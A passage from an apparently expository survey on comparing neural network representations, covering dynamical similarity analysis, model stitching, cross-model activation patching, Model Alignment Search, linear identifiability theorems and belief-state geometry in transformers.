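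For their main tests, Godara and colleagues used the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), which settles to a single point at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. They took ten values of k, represented each system with 25 functions, and computed the distances between all pairs. Then they changed the coordinate of one system in every pair from x to x + θ sin(πx). A measure of conjugacy should give the same distances after this change.

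As θ rose towards 0.30, the correlation between the old and new DSA distances fell below 0.5. The correlation for CSA stayed close to 1, and the search also recovered approximately the right θ. In another test, the systems stayed the same but one side used sines and cosines while the other used polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

The logistic tests used functions chosen in advance, whereas DSA normally uses delays. Godara and colleagues therefore also tested systems that contract towards a point, using 100 delays. They compared each system with a relabelled copy of itself, so the correct distance was zero. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became more distorted, even after division by the square root of the rank. Changing the rank did not remove the error.

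These experiments show that DSA can report large differences between conjugate systems. They provide less evidence about whether CSA would work on neural networks. Every system had a single variable, and CSA was always given a family that contained the correct relabelling, as Godara and colleagues acknowledge. For two networks with hundreds of units, nobody knows the right family in advance. If the family is too narrow, CSA will miss real conjugacies for the same reason that an affine fit misses the cube.

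A very flexible family of relabellings creates the opposite risk, because it may include some that squeeze all of network A's states into a tiny region around one of B's fixed points. B's functions are then almost constant over the relabelled states, and B's update barely moves those states. If A's list of functions includes a constant, the score will be close to zero whatever A's dynamics are. Researchers who use such a family should therefore check that the relabelled states cover the region that B visits.

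DSA's successes on the memory and ring tasks are still evidence that it can ignore some differences in shape and detect some differences in dynamics. But when a researcher doesn't already know whether two networks are conjugate, the DSA distance doesn't settle the question. A small distance shows only that the fitted operators are similar, and a large one shows only that DSA found no rotation that aligns them.

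### Learning the relabelling from the arrows of motion

*DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) skips the operators and trains a neural network to serve as the relabelling. It compares systems that change continuously, with update rules dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y). At each state x, f gives an arrow showing where the system is heading. A smooth relabelling φ carries this arrow to Dφ·f(x), where Dφ is the matrix of φ's derivatives. Training adjusts φ to make the carried arrows point the same way as g's arrows at φ(x). The score is the average cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match.

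DFORM ignores the lengths of the arrows, so it tests whether two systems follow corresponding paths, possibly at different speeds, which is a looser requirement than conjugacy. In the continuous versions of the second pair, dx/dt = −0.69x and dy/dt = −2.08y, all the arrows point towards zero, so the systems match perfectly under y = x, without cubing x.

In tests on linear systems with 32 dimensions, the score depended on how many eigenvalues had matching signs, meaning that a direction grew in both systems or shrank in both. It averaged 0.98 when all the signs matched, 0.52 when half did and −0.09 when none did. For recurrent networks with 64 units compared with exact rotated copies of themselves, the score averaged 0.925, so about 0.93 may be the highest score that identical networks of that size can reach with this training procedure.

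Chen and colleagues then trained 20 networks to remember a location and report it after a rotation that depended on the context. Ten received the context as an input, and in the other ten the context changed the connection weights. SVCCA clearly separated the two designs, but most of the networks were similar under DFORM. Plots of the trajectories support the DFORM result, since they show that most of the networks had developed a ring of slowly changing states. The number of exact fixed points on the ring varied between networks, so a strict comparison of fixed points would have counted some of these networks as different.

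DFORM has a similar squeezing problem. If one system has a single fixed point and the other has three, training sometimes compresses all of the first system's paths into the part of the second that resembles it. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the score twice, once with states sampled from each system, and keep the lower value. The score also depends on which states they sample, so for trained networks they use states close to those that occur during the task.

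The 2025 version of DFORM replaces the original relabelling network with an affine map followed by a smooth nonlinear flow. The affine part has the same form as XW + b, but it is trained to match the arrows of motion instead of the positions of paired states. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Dynamical Archetype Analysis, which also learns a smooth relabelling but matches trajectories step by step, so it treats differences in speed as differences in dynamics. DFORM requires the equations of both systems but not matched trajectories.

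### Applying these tests to transformers

Most of these methods assume that a network applies one rule over and over. A transformer's layers each have their own weights, so the natural requirement is φ_{l+1}(F_l(h)) = G_l(φ_l(h)) at each layer l, where F_l and G_l are the two networks' layers. If φ can be a different, unrestricted relabelling at every layer, this requirement is almost empty. Suppose every layer is invertible. We can choose any φ_0 and then define each later relabelling as

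φ_{l+1} = G_l ∘ φ_l ∘ F_l⁻¹,

which means undoing A's layer, relabelling, and applying B's layer. Any two such networks of equal depth and width would pass. The test becomes informative only if φ is restricted, for example to one rotation or affine map shared by all the layers.

In a recurrent network, the current state and the next input determine the next state. When a transformer's trajectory runs over tokens, its state for one token at one layer is not enough to predict the state for the next token, even with the next input, because the next state also depends directly on all the earlier tokens through attention. Delay vectors restore some of this missing context. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that DSA could be applied to transformers, but their tests of moment-to-moment dynamics used recurrent networks.

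Guilhot and colleagues came closer to modern language models by applying DSA to Mamba, a text-processing architecture with a recurrent state. On their simple tasks, most trained Mamba models had dynamics close to those of untrained ones, a pattern that CKA and Procrustes did not show. They suggest that the models learned mainly by changing how later layers read the state, but describe this as a hypothesis that needs further analysis.

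## Testing whether the matched structure does the same work in both networks

A map can reproduce nearly all the variance of network B's states and still miss the part that B's output depends on. Suppose B has two units. The first is either +14.1 or −14.1, so its variance is about 199. The second is either +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. All four combinations are equally common. B answers "yes" when the second unit is positive and "no" when it is negative, so 99.5% of the variance lies in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

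Now suppose network A's states determine B's first coordinate but are unrelated to its second. The best affine map from A predicts the first coordinate perfectly and always predicts 0 for the second, so its R² is 0.995. If we replace B's states with the mapped ones, the second coordinate is the same for every input, and B's answers are no better than guesses. A map that recovered only the second coordinate would keep every answer right, even though its R² would be 0.005.

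Testing on held-out inputs or with shuffled pairs would not reveal the problem, because the networks share the first coordinate. The similarity scores would not reveal it either. If A's second unit also takes the values ±1, independently of B's, the normalised Procrustes score is 0.995 and CKA is 0.99997.

Real networks can also depend on directions with little variance. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) passed the states of image classifiers through maps of limited rank and found that the size of a principal component did not directly correspond to the information it carried. A researcher has to run B on the mapped states to find out whether a map preserves what B uses.

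### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks.
2. Run A on an input up to a chosen layer, which gives a state h.
3. Convert h to hW + b and feed the result into B, just after the layer it is meant to replace.
4. Fit W and b on training inputs.
5. Measure the accuracy of the combined network on new inputs, and compare it with B's own accuracy.

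The same W and b usually apply at every image position in an image network and at every token in a transformer. The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They kept the later layers of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and replaced its early layers with those of three similar networks in turn. The first was trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, the second to recognise places, and the third on both collections. They trained the map on AlexNet's task. The table gives the share of photographs that each combined network misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

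| Layers replaced | Same photographs | Places | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a map, the error was above 99%, so the networks did not share coordinates. With a map, the first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever the network had learned to recognise. The later layers of the places network fitted less well, presumably because they were more specialised.

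*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) turned this into a general way to compare networks. It defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus B's own error. For pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer, across several architectures. It was at most about 5 points when one network had learned its features without labels and the other from labelled images. When an untrained network supplied the early layers as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map was not simply learning the task.

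CKA was less consistent than stitching on the same networks. In one comparison between a network trained with labels and one trained without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues note that adding units of random noise lowers CKA, as an extra direction did in the earlier example, but a stitching map can discard those units.

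Unlike CKA or a Procrustes distance, stitching can also give a different result when the two networks swap roles. When Bansal and colleagues put the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images in front of the late layers of one trained on 10,000, the combined network was more accurate than the one trained on 10,000 alone. They took this as evidence that more training data produces better features of the same kind.

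*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching using kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures. No such bound can depend on alignment alone, because stitching fails in the two-unit example even though CKA is almost exactly 1. The bound must also account for how strongly the later layers respond to each direction.

### Matching states or training on the task

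A researcher can fit the stitching map in two ways. A *state-matched* map minimises ‖XW + b − Y‖², like the affine fits described earlier, without using B's later layers. A *task-trained* map minimises the errors of the combined network. Gradient descent adjusts only W and b, and the fit doesn't use B's own states. In the two-unit example, a task-trained map only has to get the second coordinate right, so it can map the first to any value.

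Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers of three designs, each time stitching together two networks trained from different seeds. In one design, a ResNet-20, task-trained maps kept nearly all of B's accuracy, with the worst result, 80%, just after the first layer. State-matched maps worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

In the same experiments, Csiszárik and colleagues found, as mentioned earlier, that a rotation did as well as a general least-squares map at later layers. Both maps were state-matched, so this does not show that a rotation can equal a task-trained map. It is still informative, because least squares fits each direction of B's states separately, so high-variance directions do not worsen the fit to low-variance ones. A rotation has to fit all directions together, and those with the most variance dominate. At the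 later layers of these networks, this restriction evidently reduced performance little.

A closer match between states does not guarantee better behaviour. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps to undo the effect of flipping a photograph upside down, training some to match the original states and others on the classification task. From the third layer of AlexNet onwards, the maps trained on the task gave far fewer classification errors, even though they reproduced the original states less closely.

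However, a map trained on the task can succeed even when it connects layers that supposedly do different work. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a layer of one network could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in another. If stitching accuracy measured similarity, each layer would resemble many of those earlier layers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* with ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers, all trained on the same images. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' check of whether a score matches corresponding layers across seeds, and added an easier check of whether it rates each layer of a network as most similar to itself. The table shows how often each score passed.

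| Score | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Other seed: ResNet | Other seed: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| State-matched map, by remaining mismatch | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| State-matched map, by stitching accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Task-trained map, by stitching accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

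When similarity was measured by stitching accuracy, a task-trained map often made a layer look more similar to some other layer than to itself. Task training must have caused this, because it started from the state-matched map, which never had this problem. Balogh and Jelasity argue that training makes the map produce states unlike any of B's own, which B's later layers still happen to classify correctly. They recommend state-matched maps for measuring similarity.

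The Procrustes distance did poorly between networks with different seeds, perhaps partly because Balogh and Jelasity's formula does not scale the states to a common size. All the scores did poorly on the transformers, where a random guess would be right for one layer in twelve.

### Stitching networks that use different information

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) raises the more basic objection that two networks can be stitched together successfully even if they encode very different information.

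They started with images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had the same background colour, so a network could classify them by either shape or colour. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise the background colour behind random digits. They then trained a map on the original images to connect the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

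Smith and colleagues used inputs with no digits, which ruled out the explanation that the colour network's states still contained some information about shape. They also replaced the early layers with random vectors, grouped into one cluster per class. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer and the second network's accuracy on its own task.

| Source of the states | Late layers from | Stitched | Second network alone |
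|---|---|---|---|
| A network given plain colours | A classifier of grey digits | 100% | 99% |
| A network given ten kinds of photograph | A classifier of ten birds' songs | 88% | 78% |
| Random clusters | A classifier of 1,000 kinds of photograph | 100% | 76% |

Stitching did not always work. At the earliest layers, accuracy was only 15% for photographs and birdsong, and about 5% for the random clusters.

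Smith and colleagues think the stitching worked because the states were well clustered by class. When they added noise that blurred the random clusters, accuracy fell. Geometry also supports this explanation, because an affine map can send ten points to any ten targets, provided that the points do not all lie in a flat space of fewer than nine dimensions. If A's states form ten tight clusters, one map can therefore send each cluster to a state that makes B give the required answer.

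The map can even assign the wrong meaning to each cluster. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself while shifting all the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching also worked, especially at later layers, although a network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

These results also weaken the evidence that some networks have better features than others. The colour network improved the shape network's accuracy, but at some layers the shape network also improved the colour network's, and they cannot both have the better features. Stitching a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, so the map must do more than change coordinates.

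A state-matched map avoids some of these problems. It is fitted to predict B's state for the same input, so it cannot turn 7s into 8s, and it cannot be fitted from random vectors because they have no matching inputs. It does not fully solve the colour problem, because colour always identifies the digit in the original images. A map from the colour network's states could therefore predict the shape network's states well without any information about shape. To detect this, the researcher has to include images in which the two cues disagree. If a 7 has the colour that normally goes with 0, the shape network alone will classify it as a 7, while the stitched network will probably classify it as a 0.

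*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism but proposes to repair stitching. It argues that ordinary stitching fails because it ignores the networks' invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. For example, changing the digit should not affect the colour network's answer, and changing the colour should not affect the shape network's. The paper argues that training on outputs is too permissive, while matching states at the stitch is too strict because it also penalises differences that later layers ignore.

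Its alternative trains the map so that B's internal states, from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer, resemble those B produces when it runs alone. Smith and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to help. At some layers, the number of independent directions in which the shape network's states varied differed noticeably depending on which network it was stitched to, even though accuracy was high in each case.

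A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. The two networks may have no suitable linear relationship, or training may have failed to find one. Smith and colleagues trained their maps on photographs for only 20 passes over the data, with no tuning, and suggest that longer training might have worked at some of the earlier layers.

### Activation patching between networks

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state during a run and observes how the output changes. Doing this between two networks is a more specific test than stitching, because B also processes an input of its own that calls for a different answer. Suppose both networks are language models that can complete "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is":

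1. Run A on the prompt about France and record its state at "France" in a chosen layer.
2. Convert the state into B's coordinates with a map fitted on other texts.
3. Run B on the prompt about Italy, but replace its state at "Italy" in the matching layer with the converted one.
4. Let B finish, and check whether it now favours "Paris" over "Rome".

The rest of B's run still comes from the prompt about Italy, so any specific preference for "Paris" has to come from the replaced state. If the map is state-matched, it was fitted without B's answers, so a shortcut learned by training the map on the task cannot explain the result.

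The score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" measures the effect. Suppose the difference is −4 when B runs normally on the prompt about Italy, and 1.6 after the patch. To interpret this, we need to know how large the effect could be. The **within-model ceiling** comes from patching B's own state for "France" into the same place. Suppose this gives a difference of 3. The mapped state from A then recovers

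(1.6 − (−4)) / (3 − (−4)) = 0.8

of the possible effect. If B's own state had little effect, the test would reveal nothing about A, because by that layer B might already have copied the country to other positions.

A patch can raise the recovery without passing any information about France from A to B. For example, a patch that only erased the country could make "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, so the difference would be 0 and the recovery 4/7, or 0.57. The **random-state control** measures this effect by patching in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the mapped states. If the mapped states recover 0.8 and the random vectors recover 0.5, most of the 0.8 comes from disrupting B, and only the remaining 0.3 depends on what A's state contains.

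Random vectors can match the mean and covariance of real states and still differ from them in other ways, so it is also useful to patch in A's mapped state for a third country, such as Japan. B should then favour "Tokyo", and "Paris" should gain no particular advantage over "Rome".

The **unmapped-state control** patches in A's state without converting it, which is possible if the networks have the same width. If the unmapped state works as well as the mapped one, the two networks may already share coordinates, as two checkpoints from one training run might. If they don't share coordinates, the unmapped state should do no better than a random state, as in Lenc and Vedaldi's test without a map.

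The controls should use the same layer, position and pairs of prompts as the real patch. Trying many layers and reporting the best one also inflates this score, so the researcher should choose the layer using separate prompts. A later section describes related tests that researchers have run on separately trained language models, including patches between models of different languages and transfers of sparse autoencoders.

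### Model Alignment Search

A full patch replaces everything in a state, including whatever the researcher does not want to compare. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) replaces only part of the state. The method (MAS) learns one rotation for each network, so that a few coordinates of the rotated states hold the same information in both. It extends Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for coordinates that hold particular information within a single network.

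Suppose two networks count items. Network A has received five and network B three. After rotation, A's state is (5, −0.2) and B's is (3, 0.7), where the first coordinate holds the count. Replacing B's count with A's changes B's rotated state to (5, 0.7). Undoing B's rotation returns this state to B's usual coordinates, and B should then continue as though it had received five items.

For networks of equal width, the replacement state is

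h_new = [h_A Q_A D + h_B Q_B (I − D)] Q_B⁻¹.

Here h_A and h_B are the two states, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to swap. Each Q is a rotation, possibly with an overall scale. Gradient descent adjusts Q_A and Q_B to produce correct behaviour after the swap, while the networks stay frozen. Training includes swaps in both directions between the networks and swaps between two runs of the same network. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network behaves correctly for the swapped-in value.

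In the main counting task, the network receives between 1 and 20 items of three kinds, followed by a signal, and must then produce one response per item and stop. Grant trained recurrent networks and two-layer transformers to do this almost perfectly. MAS successfully transferred the behaviour between gated recurrent networks (GRUs) trained from different seeds, for both the hidden states and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). RSA gave a low similarity for the embeddings, but replacing Spearman's correlation with an ordinary one brought the similarity close to its maximum.

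MAS scores for the embeddings were also above 0.99 between different architectures. As a baseline, Grant compared these GRUs with others trained on a version of the task that used the same symbol for items and responses. That comparison scored 0.56, so a score above 0.5 can be unimpressive.

The transformers gave the opposite result, with some similarity between their hidden states under CKA and RSA but a low MAS score. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step. Changing one hidden state therefore has little lasting effect. Grant addresses this by swapping the states at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point.

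MAS can also test whether networks represent a particular quantity in the same way. Grant trained other GRUs to produce the number of items modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Using DAS, Grant found a usable count within each kind of network, but tests with MAS showed that these counts did not transfer fully between networks trained on different tasks.

A further test used GRUs trained on chains of additions and subtractions. These networks had to track the running total and the number of operations left. The count from the original task was more interchangeable with the number of operations left than with the total. Part of the difference came from the range of values, since the total could reach 20 and the number of operations only 10. Restricting the total to 10 or less raised its score considerably, but the score was still lower than that for the number of operations left.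 The networks apparently represent numbers differently for counting in steps and for arithmetic.

Stitching scored higher than MAS in the comparison between tasks, but Grant argues that the stitching scores were too high. In GRUs with 128 units, both DAS and MAS needed about four coordinates to transfer the counting behaviour, while a stitching map of rank 2 transferred it almost perfectly. A stitching map replaces the whole state, so it only has to produce one state that works for each required behaviour. It can also build that state from directions in A that have no effect on A's own output. MAS makes this harder because the same coordinates must also work when swapped within A.

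The two methods are the same when MAS swaps every coordinate. Then D is the identity, and h_new is h_A Q_A Q_B⁻¹, which is a rotation with a scale, trained on the task. Like generalised Procrustes analysis, MAS uses only one map per network, so comparing ten networks takes ten matrices, while stitching every pair in both directions takes 90.

Part of Smith and colleagues' objection still applies to MAS. If the colour network and the shape network both hold the class of an image in a few coordinates, swapping those coordinates could work in every direction, even though the networks obtain the class from different features. The score depends on whether the networks' computed values are interchangeable, so finding out how they computed them requires inputs with conflicting cues. Grant also acknowledges that the tasks are simple and that the method may not remove all activity irrelevant to behaviour.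 Grant reports a more practical test in which MAS can reveal toxicity in copies of a DeepSeek language model fine-tuned on toxic or non-toxic text.

Another version is for cases where the researcher can record from one network but not change its states, as with many brain recordings. It trains the rotations on the accessible network's behaviour and also trains them to produce states that resemble recorded ones with the right value of the swapped quantity. Grant tested it on two GRUs, treating one as inaccessible during training and then checking swaps into it. This version recovered more of the behaviour than a rotation trained only to match states, which did better than stitching trained on behaviour in the accessible direction. Checking swaps into a real brain would still require stimulating its cells.

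## When equal outputs already imply a linear fit

If two language models predict the same next-token probabilities after every text, then under mild conditions a linear map carries one model's last hidden states exactly onto the other's, however differently the models compute them. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for a large family of networks that includes most classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. A good linear fit between the last hidden states of two such models is therefore unsurprising when their outputs are equal.

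### Subtracting log-probabilities

These networks turn the last hidden state into probabilities by comparing it with one fixed vector per output. Let f(x) be the last hidden state for input x, and let g(y) be the vector for output y, usually a column of the final weight matrix. Then

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all outputs. Suppose networks A and B have the same width d and agree on every probability.

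1. Pick two outputs, y and y₀, and subtract their log-probabilities. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels: log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The left side is equal for A and B, so the right side is too: f_A(x)·(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) = f_B(x)·(g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)).
3. Do this for d outputs y₁, …, y_d, always with the same y₀. Put A's differences g_A(y_i) − g_A(y₀) into the columns of a d × d matrix L_A, and B's into L_B. With states as row vectors, the d equations become f_A(x)L_A = f_B(x)L_B.
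4. If L_B is invertible, f_B(x) = f_A(x)W, where W = L_A L_B⁻¹.

W depends only on the output vectors, so one matrix works for every input. If L_A is also invertible, so is W. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. If the final layer also has biases, the same steps give f_B(x) = f_A(x)W + b.

### Why the map need not be a rotation

The proof allows W to be any invertible matrix, because the output vectors can compensate for a stretching of the states, as can the weights after any linear layer. Suppose A's states vary equally in two directions, and W doubles one coordinate and halves the other. A rotation with the best scale then has an R² of only 0.74, though the outputs are identical. If there are d directions and W stretches one far more than the rest, R² can fall almost to 1/d.

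The architecture can supply the missing restriction. Many language models apply RMSNorm just before the final weights. Once the RMSNorm gains are folded into those weights, the last states of two such models all have the same length. So f_A(x)WWᵀf_A(x)ᵀ = f_A(x)f_A(x)ᵀ for every input x. If the states are varied enough, then WWᵀ = I, and equal outputs imply a perfect rotation fit between the two models.

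This applies only to states read after the normalisation. RMSNorm discards the length of the residual-stream vector, so two models can have equal outputs even if their vectors differ in length by a factor that varies with the input. Their states just before the normalisation might therefore not be related by any linear map.

### What the theorem requires

The diversity condition needs at least d + 1 outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional states, so it has more than enough. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer has too few. The differences between its output vectors span at most nine dimensions, so its states can vary freely in the other 503 without changing any output probability. *All or None* (2024) drops the condition and proves a weaker relation, which also covers models of different widths.

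The two networks must also have the same possible outputs, which rules out pairs of language models with different tokenizers. The proof covers only the last hidden state, because the output probabilities depend on earlier states in more complicated ways.

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues used CCA to check how closely real ones follow the theorem. For two small classifiers with 18 classes and two-dimensional states, the average correlation rose to almost 1 during training. For networks that learned to match patches of the same photograph, it rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units (64 to 8,192). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more alike than any of three earlier layers. This is the expected pattern, although the theorem does not strictly cover these models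 because their widths differ.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far two output distributions differ. It averages log p_A(y|x) − log p_B(y|x), weighting each output by the probability that A gives it. Suppose A gives a token a probability of one in a million and B gives it one in a billion. This token adds about 0.000007 to the divergence, which is negligible. But the proof uses unweighted log-probabilities, which differ by 6.9 for this token.

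Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, built a counterexample from this gap. In its simplest form, each output has a vector of length ρ pointing in its own direction in a plane, and the state for each input points close to the vector of the right answer. They build network B by exchanging the directions among the outputs and moving each cluster of states along with its output vector. Both networks still give the highest probability to the same answer for every input, but they rank the wrong answers differently. As ρ grows, the wrong answers become so improbable that their ranking barely affects the output distributions, while the states stay where they were.

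| Length of the output vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Training can produce something similar. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last states on ten classes of images. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their states was 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar states. It is weaker evidence that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee them either, because the KL divergence between the two networks was large, about 1.1. With only two dimensions, the ten clusters also almost have to line up around a circle, where their order can easily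 vary. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar states.

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores f(x)·g(y) directly, after subtracting each input's average score. If D² is the average squared distance between the two networks' scores, then

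mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the variance of A's scores in the least variable of the d directions they span. A small KL divergence implies a small D² only if no probability falls below some τ, and then only through

D² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 23 million. This makes the guarantee useless for a language model, and the 2026 paper shows that the dependence on τ cannot be much improved.

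The same paper tested the difference by training student networks to copy a teacher's outputs, using either the KL divergence or the distance between scores.

| Data | What the student minimised | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 classes | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial, 7 classes | Score distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 |
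| Photographs, 100 classes | Score distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

On a third dataset, of bird pictures, a linear readout could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's states, but it did barely better than guessing from the KL students' states. On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on scores ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. The KL students had therefore also copied the outputs less well, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the results.

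### From an affine fit to similar outputs

Chan and colleagues (2024) study the opposite implication, from a linear fit to equal outputs, in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*. An encoder here is a network that turns a text into a vector, and two encoders are affinely homotopic if affine maps carry each exactly onto the other. When two encoders are not affinely homotopic, Chan and colleagues measure the largest error that the best affine map makes on any text.

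Suppose this error is at most ε for the map from A to B, and a linear classifier with weights V works on B's states. We can then use the same classifier on A's states by mapping them first. This changes the classifier's scores by at most ‖V‖ε, where ‖V‖ is the most that V can stretch a vector, and its probabilities by at most a constant times that. A small ε guarantees similar results on every task, as long as the classifier's weights are moderate. A high R² doesn't guarantee this because R² is an average. That is how a fit with an R² of 0.995 could leave B's answers no better than guesses in the earlier example.

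Like the R² of an affine fit, this error depends on the direction of the map. Chan and colleagues compared 25 copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds, and the related models ELECTRA and RoBERTa. Some encoders were easier to map to than others, whichever encoder the map started from. On three datasets, encoders whose states spanned more directions tended to be harder to map to, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.61.

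They also tested whether a closer fit correlates with more similar classifier outputs. For film review sentiment, the correlation was 0.94 for the Procrustes mismatch and 0.23 for CKA. The rank correlations were only 0.10 and 0.09, so a few unusual pairs may account for most of the 0.94.

### Belief states

In the results so far, one network's states predict another's. For some artificial data, theory predicts the shape of the states directly. The data come from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list of probabilities a belief state. If η is the current belief, as a row vector, the belief after seeing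 token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, from hidden state i, emits x and moves to j. The column of ones, **1**, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit has three hidden states: "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random bit comes next". An observer who has seen nothing assigns them probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Seeing a 1 changes these to (1/3, 0, 2/3), because the 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so 0 comes next and the probabilities become (1, 0, 0).

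If the second token is 0, the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0). This belief and the initial one both give the next token an even chance of being 1. If it is 1, however, they lead to different beliefs, (0, 0, 1) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and so to different predictions. An observer who remembered only the next-token probabilities would lose information needed for later predictions. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must therefore keep the whole belief in its state. For transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, Shai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

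Their main test uses Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each hidden state favours its own token and tends to persist. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains that one parameter sets how much each token reveals about the hidden state and another sets how often that state changes. A belief gives each hidden state a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted an affine map from its final residual stream, which has 64 numbers per token, to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

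They ran three controls:

- **Earlier checkpoints:** the fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error of the fit fell.
- **Held-out inputs:** a map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%.
- **Shuffled beliefs:** when they paired the states with the wrong beliefs, the map sent every state to the centre of the triangle.

The held-out test is easier than it looks because many held-out inputs share their recent tokens with a fitted input, and so lead to similar beliefs.

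### How much of the Mess3 fit follows from good predictions

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief. With the settings in this experiment, the hidden state persists with probability 0.9, moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, and emits its own token with probability 0.85. Multiplying these out gives

p(token) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in that token's hidden state).

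The beliefs are therefore an affine function of the output probabilities. The last hidden state is linearly related to the logarithms of these probabilities, and the logarithm is only moderately curved between 0.11 and 0.77. So any network of this kind that predicts Mess3 well should have an approximate copy of the fractal at its last layer.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) examined the same trained transformer on every sequence of up to eight tokens. They compared the ordinary least-squares map with a ridge map and with Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses directions by their effect on the output. They then changed the state along each method's directions to represent a new belief, and measured how far the outputs were from the correct ones for that belief.

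| Method | Error in the beliefs | Variance of the states along its directions | Error in the outputs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.00000001 | 0.21 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 5.1 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 9.7 | 0.0019 |

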